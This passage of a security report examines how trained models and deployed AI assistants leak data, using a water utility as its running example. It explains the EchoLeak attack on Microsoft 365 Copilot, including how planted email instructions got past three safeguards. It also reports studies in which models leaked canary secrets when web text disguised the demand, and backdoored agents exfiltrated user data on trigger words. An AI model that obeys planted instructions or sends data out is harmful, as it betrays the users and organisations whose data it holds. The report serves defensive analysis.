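| Electricity | The people under test | 6.7% | 73% |
| Electricity | Other people | 0.9% | 13% |
| EEG | The people under test | 23% | 100% |
| EEG | Other people | 2.4% | 42% |

A weak signal in one record becomes a strong one when the attacker combines thousands of records from the same customer. Group privacy describes the same effect in theory. An operator who tested only single readings would measure a leak of under 7% and could miss that an attacker can identify most customers.

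The higher figures depend on the attacker already having the readings of the people under test. Such an attacker learns only that the vendor used those readings. Each run included 20 outside customers, so an attack with no false alarms among them could still produce many among a million. Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but they removed any with an average use below 200 kilowatts, by their measure. No ordinary home uses that much, so the data probably describe businesses or large buildings, which makes the experiment more relevant to infrastructure than its description suggests.

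The measured risk depends as much on the strength of the attack as on the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) had tested six forecasting models on two medical data sets, using trends and seasonal patterns to infer which records were in the training data. When Johansson and colleagues tried that method on the electricity data, it identified almost no individual records at a low false alarm rate. A vendor that relied on it would have concluded that its model was safe.

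### Meter readings rebuilt from gradients

In federated learning, simple division can recover a record from the gradient of a single linear layer. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker can recover records from the gradients of complete forecasting models. Three of their four data sets contained electricity data, including readings from London smart meters. Each record in these three sets held one day of readings and the next day's readings, which the model had to predict. The attacker was a server that followed the rules of the scheme but kept the gradients. It also knew the model's design and had some similar data.

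The attack starts from invented readings, computes the gradient they would produce and adjusts them, over 5,000 steps, until that gradient matches the real one. It favours readings that repeat from day to day, as electricity use tends to. The error scale runs from 0, a perfect copy, to 2. Against a simple network and a batch of one record, the error was below 0.0001, so the server in effect had the household's readings. Against a temporal convolutional network, a more complex design, the error for the first day was about 0.09 on the Portuguese data and 0.19 on the London data. The attack recovered the second day almost exactly.

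Larger batches made the attack harder. With four records per batch, the error on the Portuguese data was about 0.5, but it fell to 0.12 when the attacker used the daily pattern and similar clues. Networks built entirely from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compress a series step by step and discard detail, prevented a close reconstruction. The attacker could still make out the trend, which may be the information a pumping station needs to keep secret.

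Real training often uses much larger batches. Johansson and colleagues, for example, trained their electricity models on batches of 1,024 records. The results of *TS-Inverse* therefore apply best to sites that send an update after a few days of data. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks of this kind became substantially weaker under assumptions less favorable to the attacker. A server that manipulates the training can overcome the protection of large batches, but the server in *TS-Inverse* did not try this.

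### What makes an operator's model leak

The number of times something is repeated in the training data is a poor guide to whether it will leak, although repetition is the usual explanation for memorisation. In the medical notes, where doctors often copied text from one visit to the next, Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the reproduced passages that were both revealing and unique to a patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. In the discharge summaries, however, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that context and usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

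Sensor data instead repeat because developers usually cut a long series into overlapping windows. When each window starts one hour after the last, as in the electricity experiment, most readings appear in 120 windows. The water utility's vendor would probably do something similar, so a pressure reading that the historian stores once could enter the training data many times.

The size of a data set also depends on what one counts. Johansson and colleagues found that leakage fell as they trained on data from more customers. The water utility has some 630 million readings but only 40 stations, so its data set is small if stations are the equivalent of customers. However, smaller data sets do not always leak more. In tests by Szep and colleagues, a set of 2,553 pathology reports leaked less than the much larger set of discharge summaries, partly, they believe, because it contained fewer names.

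Developers can easily measure overfitting by comparing a model's performance on training data and new data, but the comparison is a limited guide to how much the model leaks. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) trained 44 networks on images and 44 on tabular data, and attacked each with 64 shadow models. Models with a larger gap between training and new data were easier to attack overall, with correlations of 0.67 for images and 0.54 for tabular data. But the gap was a poor predictor of how many records an attacker could identify with one false alarm in 1,000, with correlations of 0.04 for images and −0.34 for tabular data. Johansson and colleagues stopped training early to limit overfitting, and still identified most electricity customers. N-HiTS also leaked more than the less accurate model, for which the best attack found 38% of the customers.

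Fine-tuning matters most for the utility's office assistant. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study in which membership attacks on the original training data of large language models barely beat guessing, while fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. The effect varies, though. When Szep and colleagues supplied the first letter, they extracted 83 names from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before fine-tuning and 48 after. The assistant was not trained on the utility's documents, so nobody can extract them from its parameters. Fine-tuning it on old maintenance logs could make extraction possible.

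### The case that the danger is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer argues that European regulation wrongly treats the release of a trained model almost like the release of its training data. An attacker who has only the model must carry out a privacy attack to recover the data, and most such attacks seem less effective in practice than the literature suggests. If so, developers may often be giving up accuracy for protection they don't need.

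In his argument about membership, an attacker knows a few facts about a neighbour, such as age and job. If the training data cover only part of the population, a matching record may belong to someone else, and the neighbour can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the neighbour is included. The attacker might still learn a confidential fact about the neighbour, but only if the matching records agree on it. This second case applies to the water utility, because the vendor used every reading.

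The argument is weaker when the attacker knows more. Two customers are unlikely to share 15,000 hourly meter readings, and few patients share a name and a date of birth, so a match is very unlikely to be someone else. Membership can also reveal a diagnosis, as Domingo-Ferrer accepts. Anyone who learned that a patient was in the medical model's training data would know that the patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses.

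He also cites a review in which no membership attack met four requirements together: a target that is not overfitted, a target that is accurate, reliable answers and a reasonable amount of computation. The electricity experiment comes close to meeting all four. The team limited overfitting, attacked a strong forecasting model and needed only 64 shadow models, which is probably a reasonable number to train when the networks are small. But the attack was reliable only when the attacker had the readings of the customers under test. With other people's data, it missed 87% of those customers, which supports Domingo-Ferrer's doubts about ordinary attackers.

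Domingo-Ferrer dismisses property inference only as a threat to the privacy of individuals, so his argument does not cover a utility's pumping schedule. In the method he describes, the attacker trains many models on data with a given property and many on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. One such attack revealed whether a model's training data included Google's network traffic. To find a pumping schedule this way, an attacker would need the model file and realistic data from many similar pumping stations. A rival vendor might have such data, but few others would.

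Domingo-Ferrer's first argument against reconstruction is the computation it requires. Testing every possible record is like guessing a cryptographic key, and becomes infeasible at around 64 bits of information. A window of 100 sensor readings with 1,000 possible values each would hold nearly 1,000 bits if the readings were independent. Real readings are not independent, but the number of candidates is still enormous, so brute force looks hopeless against a maintenance model. A four-digit door code, however, has only about 13 bits, far below the threshold. Attacking a language model also takes much less guessing because the model generates the candidates, and one prompt per patient was enough in the medical experiment. Domingo-Ferrer counts prompting as a form of guessing. That is fair if the attacker knows nothing about the target, but less so if the attacker has an appointment reminder.

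Recognising a success is harder, because a real attacker, unlike a researcher, can't compare a reconstruction with the original, and a plausible record may be invented. Ronaghi and colleagues reported that when the attacker knew the appointment details, every HIV disclosure was correct. However, almost half of their 200 test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of the patients in the training data. Such a small test could miss an error rate of one in 100 among patients without HIV. At that rate, at least half of the model's HIV disclosures across the training data would be false.

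Attackers have some ways to check whether recovered data is real. If the service reveals probabilities, they can compare the probability of a suspected record with the probabilities of similar invented records. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* makes this kind of comparison with text from outside the training data. Attackers can also try a recovered password or door code. In federated learning, the server can compute the gradient of its reconstruction and compare it with the gradient it received. A close match is strong evidence for a single record in a simple network, but in a GRU different readings can produce nearly the same gradient.

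Lastly, Domingo-Ferrer argues that gradient attacks work only in federated and similar training. *TS-Inverse* shows that this limit does not protect an operator that chose federated learning to keep its readings private.

### Copying the model itself

Model theft can mean copying a model or imitating it. A thief who breaks into the vendor's storage can copy the parameter file and have exactly the same model. A thief with only a customer's login can send the model readings, record its failure estimates and train a substitute on the pairs.

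An attacker can copy a very simple model exactly. Suppose the maintenance model multiplies each of ten readings by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. It has eleven unknown numbers, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough. When every reading is set to zero, the model returns the constant. Setting one reading to 1, keeping the others at zero and subtracting the constant from the result gives that reading's weight. The vendor might notice the first query in its log, because it describes a pump with no pressure, flow or vibration.

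A neural network has no such general shortcut. The thief has to train a substitute model on many answers, and the substitute is reliable only for conditions like those in the queries. If it was trained on normal days, it may be useless when a main bursts. If the service replies only "healthy" or "inspect", each answer carries less information than a precise failure estimate, so the thief needs more of them.

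Someone who wanted a similar product might not need to steal anything. In the electricity experiment, the attacker prepared by building 64 models like the target, using meter data and knowledge of the training method. A company with records from its own pumps could do the same. The stolen file is commercially valuable mainly because it saves the thief from collecting three years of data on readings and failures, and the vendor bears most of that loss.

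A copied model endangers the utility because the thief can experiment on it unobserved. With an exact copy, a saboteur could try thousands of false pressure readings offline until some hid a failing pump, then feed only those to the real system. A good imitation might also work, though the saboteur couldn't be sure that the real model would react the same way. An exact copy would also let the thief run unlimited membership tests without leaving a trace in the vendor's logs, and would supply the parameters that property inference needs.

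The file might also reveal some facts directly. Developers often rescale readings before training, as Meijer and colleagues did using the lowest and highest value in each data set. Such a model works only if new readings are rescaled the same way, so the two values usually accompany it. A thief could then read the lowest and highest pressure in the training data without any attack.

The file does not contain the readings or the utility's network diagrams. An intruder who got into the vendor's storage would probably find the readings more useful than the model.

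## Experiments on leaks from AI systems in use

The water utility's office assistant retrieves manuals and network diagrams only while in use, so attacks on the trained model cannot expose them. An attacker can instead try to read them at any point between the document store and the log.

### The route of one question

When a technician asks the assistant about a valve, the software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The search index holds an embedding for every passage in the document store, and the software picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. It then sends a prompt containing the question, these passages and some standing instructions to a language model on an outside provider's servers. The model may use a tool, such as a search of the maintenance schedule, before it answers. The answer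 comes back a few words at a time.

| Point on the route | What could leak | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Full text of manuals and diagrams | An intruder, or anyone who can question the assistant |
| Search index | Embeddings of the same passages | An intruder at the utility or at the company hosting the index |
| Prompt on the provider's servers | Signs that a customer recently sent a certain text | Another customer of the provider |
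| Model | Anything in the prompt or the session's memory | Someone who tampered with the model before the utility got it |
| Connected tools and displayed output | Anything the assistant can read | Someone who plants text where the assistant will read it |
| Network connection | Size and timing of encrypted messages | Anyone who can watch the traffic |
| Log | Questions, retrieved pages and answers | An intruder at the utility or the provider |

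The document store and the log usually hold plain text, so an intruder who reaches them can copy it. The other routes depend on how AI systems work, and researchers have tested several of these routes.

### Text rebuilt from embeddings

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed text from the numbers in its embeddings. In their best setting, they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. An organisation that deletes its text and stores only the embeddings could therefore still leak the text.

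One method for recovering text from a stolen embedding uses two models. The first turns the embedding into a rough guess at the text, perhaps "pump 3 broke on Tuesday". The attacker computes the embedding of this guess and compares it with the stolen one. The second model uses the difference to propose a better guess, perhaps "pump 3 failed on Tuesday". The attacker repeats the comparison and correction until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one.

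In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to two commercial embedding services and an older open model, GTR-base. The attacker had the embeddings, knew which service had produced them and could submit text to it. They trained the attack on web passages and tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

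| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General questions and requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Snippets of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were ordinary requests containing words such as "symptom", not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. A utility's configuration files probably resemble the code more than the prose. Small errors also make a recovered configuration file less useful. For example, an attacker who recovers address 1260 instead of 1250 has the wrong circuit breaker. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack got names or numbers right. Search indexes also tend to hold passages much longer than 80 characters, and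 the experiment provides no recovery rate for passages of that length.

Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which is affordable for a determined thief. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer attack, Zero2Text, that needs no training and uses an existing language model to propose candidate sentences. However, every reconstruction attack the paper compares requires either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding service, but a utility that ran a private embedding model and guarded it would deny a thief that access.

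Inversion matters most when the embeddings are stored apart from the text, for example when an outside company hosts only the index. Many retrieval systems store each passage beside its embedding, so a thief who copies both gets the text without needing inversion.

### Documents obtained by asking

Someone who can question the assistant may be able to get documents without breaking into anything. According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), each question has to make the assistant's search return documents the attacker has not yet seen and make the model repeat them closely.

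An attacker may only want to know whether a document exists. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks in which someone asks questions the assistant can answer only if a particular document is in the store. At the utility, the answers could reveal that a penetration-test report covers station 17, even if the assistant refuses to quote the report.

Copying a whole store is harder. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) judge in *ALDEN* that earlier attacks typically had low extraction rates and limited practical effect. Their own attack estimates which topics the store covers to choose more varied questions. They had an interest in stressing the weakness of earlier methods, but arithmetic also suggests that bulk copying is slow. If the utility's store holds 2,000 pages and each answer reveals two, an attacker needs at least 1,000 questions, all of which would appear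 in the log.

The utility's assistant is for staff, so this attacker would be an employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen login. How much they gain depends on whose permissions the search uses. If the search returns only documents the user is allowed to open, the assistant mainly saves the attacker time. If it uses one account with access to everything, a contractor could obtain documents they could not open on the file server.

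### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without a login by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a supplier's manual that an AI assistant will later read.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. Attackers used to type commands in SQL, a language for controlling databases, into web forms, and badly written sites passed them to the database, which ran them. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command.

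A language model does not separate instructions from data. The standing instructions, the retrieved manual and the technician's question reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can label the manual as data or train the model to give it less weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow planted instructions but do not rule it out, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will exist.

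In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make AI models leak a secret. They gave six models a canary, a unique fake secret whose appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. The models could read web pages and use simulated tools, which recorded every attempt to send data but sent nothing. GPT-4o never leaked the canary when a page openly demanded it, but leaked it in up to 100% of trials, depending on the wording, when the page presented sending it as a routine technical requirement.

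Rahman and Kim then removed the rule that told the models to keep the secret confidential. Open demands still failed every time, and the success rate of disguised demands rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the models wrongly treated the planted text as part of their task, rather than overriding a rule. A utility that only adds "never reveal network diagrams" to its assistant's instructions may therefore gain little protection.

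GPT-4o dates from 2024, and results vary widely between models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating tools, on long software jobs that involved running commands and using remote services. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average when a language model judged the results, and in 15.4% when fixed rules did. By the first measure, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. These figures cover malicious instructions in general, so they are not rates of data theft.

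Every trial in such a benchmark contains an attack, so the results don't measure how often attackers try. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy, but sending another email costs almost nothing.

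### The three conditions for theft

A model that obeys planted text can leak data only if it has access to data and a way to send it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions that together allow theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

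The utility's assistant meets the first condition because it can retrieve network diagrams, and it meets the second if it reads incoming email or manuals from outside suppliers. The third is the easiest to overlook, because an assistant with no email tool can still send data out if it displays a link or an image from the web. Details from a diagram could be added to the image's web address, and the outside server would receive them when the user's computer requested the image.

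Removing any one condition blocks this kind of theft. An assistant that can search diagrams but cannot send data outside could not leak them to an attacker, though a planted instruction could still make it give a technician false answers. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products since April 2023 and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. An operator who connects tools from several suppliers may open another route that none of those suppliers controls.

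Laboratory tests with simulated tools leave out the operator's own network. Rahman and Kim counted a recorded attempt to send the secret as a leak, though at a real utility a firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses might have stopped it. Their rates measure how often a model tries to send the secret, which is an upper limit on how often the secret would get out under the same attacks.

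The model itself can also be untrusted. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned agents so that certain ordinary words made them retrieve a user's stored information and send it out through normal tool calls. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the hidden behaviour appeared in more than 94% of trials, all of which used invented user profiles and isolated tools. A utility that downloaded such a model would be at risk even if every document the model read were genuine.

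Because prompt injection may never disappear, David C also advises operators to monitor their systems, possibly by logging the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. But such a log holds another copy of every diagram the assistant retrieves.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 they reported a flaw, named EchoLeak, that allowed an outsider to steal data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

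An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question, and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. As instructed, Copilot put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

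Microsoft had placed several safeguards along this path, and the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the instructions read like a normal request to the recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them.
- The display loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

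The attack is called zero-click because the employee did not have to open a link or attachment. It still depended on the employee asking Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. The attack could reach only what Copilot could read on that employee's behalf, so an engineer with access to every network diagram would have been a better target than a receptionist.

A utility that uses Teams probably allows its computers to connect to it, so a firewall that blocked unknown sites might not have stopped data leaving through the service. The demonstration could not establish whether the attack would have worked on a particular utility's network.

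Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to act. Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the only known use was the researchers' demonstration. Microsoft reported no evidence of misuse, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* relays the company's statement that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. This assurance rests mainly on Microsoft's own records, since victims would have had difficulty noticing an attack in which the planted instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email.

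STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a command-injection flaw that could disclose information over a network, with no known exploitation. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another information disclosure flaw, which also required no action from customers.

### Prompts in a shared cache

An attacker can sometimes learn about a prompt without access to the assistant that sent it. A language model performs a long calculation on each prompt before answering. Many prompts begin with the same text, so providers cache the results for that text and reuse them. When the beginning of a prompt is in the cache, the answer arrives faster and the provider often charges less for the prompt.

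If an AI provider's customers share a prompt cache, one customer can submit a guess at another's prompt, and a fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven commercial providers shared caches among all customers in 2024. At least five providers then made changes.

Customers can end up sharing a cache again when a company stands between them and the provider, for example by running a gateway, software that passes many customers' prompts to the provider under one account. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. Customer A sent a long random text, customer B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated text. The provider reported how many tokens of each prompt came from its cache. If B's first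 prompt drew on the cache and the unrelated one did not, B had detected that A sent the same text. This happened with all five gateways and both providers when the customers shared one provider account, and none of the gateways gave customers separate accounts by default.

The utility could face this risk if its assistant's supplier sent every client's prompts through one account. Another client could then check whether someone had recently used a certain supplier's manual, but not which client had used it. The attacker would need to reproduce everything that came before the manual in the prompt, including the assistant supplier's standing instructions, because the cache matches text only from the beginning of the prompt.

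Reading unknown text is much harder than confirming a guess because the attacker has to test possible continuations one token at a time. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted, carrying 16 bits of information, slightly more than a random four-digit door code. The method needs a cache that reports small differences, stays on the same server and keeps the entry long enough for many attempts. Other routes did not always meet these conditions.

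Earlier attacks relied on response times instead of reported counts of cached tokens. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to reconstruct other users' prompts, but recovered less once more than about 200 people used the server. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured how other traffic affects the timing signal. On a server with real users, the average timing gap between cached and uncached replies was 0.78 standard deviations. Adding two simulated users reduced it to 0.21, which made the two kinds of reply hard to tell apart. Timing attacks demonstrated on a quiet machine may therefore work poorly against a busy service. Heavy traffic does not protect against attacks that use the provider's reported count of cached tokens, because that count is exact.

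### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of an answer but usually not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. If a provider sends each token separately, someone watching the connection can tell a five-letter token from a two-letter one. Weiss and colleagues used token lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and infer the topic of 55%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

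*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examines whether an observer can pick out conversations on one chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies and used these data to train classifiers to recognise the topic, keeping 20 versions of the question for testing.

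McDonald and Bar Or then estimated the results for an observer who watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. But judging by the published figures, each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would have cut the estimated share of correct alerts from 100% to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their estimate extrapolates from a small test. They also found that accuracy improved with more training data, so an observer who collected more might do better than they did.

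An observer of the utility's connection would learn a topic, such as a pump failure, but would not get the network diagram. The observer would have to choose the topic in advance and collect sample traffic from the model the utility uses. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could be such an observer.

All the measurements were made before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to streamed replies to disguise their length. Some other providers declined to make changes or never responded.

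## Tests and scans of AI services in operation

Laboratory attacks show that prompts can leak, but not whether anyone is stealing customers' prompts today. To find out, security companies have sent fake secrets through commercial AI services, searched the internet for exposed AI systems and set up decoys that record attackers. Most of these companies sell protection against the dangers they report, so they have a reason to publish alarming results.

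### How a fake secret identifies a leak

Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on 19 November. Every prompt contained its own canaries, such as web links, passwords and access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider. The keys worked but opened only empty accounts.

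The method depends on putting each secret in only one prompt and recording which provider received it. Suppose the researchers send key 1 to provider A and key 2 to provider B, and a week later AWS records an attempt to log in with key 1. The key is too long and random to guess, so whoever tried it had almost certainly read the prompt or a copy of it. A thief could also have stolen the researchers' own list of keys, but would probably have tried keys sent to many providers, not just those sent to A.

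A prompt can pass through several companies before it reaches a model. An aggregator offers customers one connection to many models and forwards each prompt to an inference provider, the company that runs the model. Every company on the route can see the whole prompt and response, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). When a thief uses a key from a prompt, researchers know which prompt leaked, but not always which company leaked it. They can narrow the search by comparing routes. If thieves use keys sent through an aggregator to provider A, but never keys sent through the same aggregator to provider B, the leak is probably at A.

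A thief may have copied a prompt even if nobody ever uses the canary key planted in it. Someone searching stolen prompts for network diagrams, for example, would have no need to log in to a cloud account with the key. The number of leaks detected with canaries is therefore a minimum.

### Three break-ins the providers had missed

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found attackers had stolen data from at least three inference providers, which Dragos did not name. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The providers were also handling real customers' prompts, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

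In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the study, some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were probably copying requests as they arrived, since no model had answered the rejected ones. A utility could have lost a network diagram this way even if its assistant had only returned an error message.

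The attackers tried some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched the AWS services that hold passwords and tried to create user accounts. In total, the planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. On 1 November the attackers behind the largest break-in also began using ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing.

A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about one in 10,000, but that fraction does not measure a customer's risk. Dragos spread its prompts over many services and several months, and the attackers took everything it sent to one provider at certain times. If the water utility's assistant had used that provider, every question in those periods would probably have leaked, along with the manual pages and diagrams retrieved to answer it.

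The results also do not show what share of all AI traffic leaks. Canaries show only what happened to the researchers' own prompts, and Dragos chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each. The number of break-ins is still significant because Dragos discovered all three without access to the providers' systems.

### Resellers and opened links

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, describes sellers who offered cheap access to models and logged requests to collect secrets. Researchers had planted links and fake passwords in their prompts. People on home internet connections then opened the links in a browser and tried the passwords by hand on the researchers' test servers.

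Dragos did not name the marketplace. It also found that another service was forwarding some of its customers' requests there without telling them. One of these sellers could therefore have read prompts from a utility that had never heard of the marketplace.

An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login with a stolen key, because software may open a link to check it for malware or to answer a question about the page. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They did so even when the prompts went through US companies that resell those models.

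On 24 November, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, explained similar behaviour by its own systems. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax disabled the monitoring on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It said it had found no sign that the prompts or responses it checked had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

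In another case, a planted link appeared in a company chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Automatic scanning is a less convincing explanation here, as the pattern suggests that someone had kept the link and shared it with colleagues.

Large US providers also opened links after a request had ended. One opened a link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service. The late visit shows that the company kept the link, but not that anyone misused the prompt, since a search company may have ordinary reasons to revisit a web page.

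### Zero data retention under test

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. Some aggregators let customers mark a request as requiring zero data retention, and then send it only to providers that have made this promise. The provider can still see the prompt, because its computers have to read it to produce an answer.

In two of the three break-ins, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. The providers may still have kept their promise not to retain these requests, because an attacker who copies prompts as they arrive gets them even if the provider deletes its own copies a second later.

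A provider's promise to delete prompts can still limit how much an attacker gets. If the provider does delete them, someone who breaks in during October will not find prompts from July. This matters most for network diagrams, which stay accurate for years.

The Chinese laboratory's systems opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The rate for all requests was more than half, so the marking offered no obvious protection. However, an opened link does not prove that the laboratory stored the rest of the prompt. MiniMax, for example, said its monitoring had recorded only links and internet addresses.

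OpenRouter, one of the aggregators whose customers the findings affected, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It had also withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (providers' connection points for particular models), some of them only as a precaution.

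OpenRouter did not name the providers it removed, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and says that not every affected provider has published one. OpenRouter stressed that the research had not shown any breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter is now adapting the canary test to run continuously and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost their status must pass validation to regain it. These plans suggest that OpenRouter had previously relied largely on what providers told it. In May 2026, OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaimed responsibility for how models handled customers' inputs, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies.

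### What internet scans count

Canaries can test only services that accept the researchers' prompts. An internet scan covers far more systems but provides less information about each one. The scanner sends a request to an address, and the reply may show what software is running there and whether it requires a login.

The security company TrendAI scanned 21.6 million web addresses and 4.6 million devices for a September 2026 report. *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that the company warned that little-known AI tools are creating serious hazards for infrastructure organisations. TrendAI reasons that many of their vendors have received little security scrutiny, so customers can't easily tell how well the products are protected.

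That is a good reason for an operator to investigate a vendor, but it is not evidence that the vendor has lost data. A reachable server may be well defended, and a scan cannot show what lies behind a login. It is also hard to tell from a scan whose data a server holds, because an address often leads to a hosting company. For instance, a scan might find the servers of the water utility's predictive-maintenance vendor without linking them to any water utility.

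A second scan in 2026, by researchers at the company Mysterium VPN, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the web server will respond. Some of the other 36,000 may have required a key at a later step, and others may have been experiments with no sensitive data. The count does not show what data the endpoints held or whether any intruder had accessed them.

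Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned published data rather than systems in operation. The scan covered all 187 million files in the public data sets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 data sets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

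The credentials found in the scan all worked and anyone could have downloaded them, so they are stronger evidence of danger than an open port. The scan did not show how many of them thieves had used. An operator's credentials could also be exposed without an attack on the operator, for example if a contractor published old maintenance logs as training data for other developers and overlooked a password in them.

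### What attackers did to decoys

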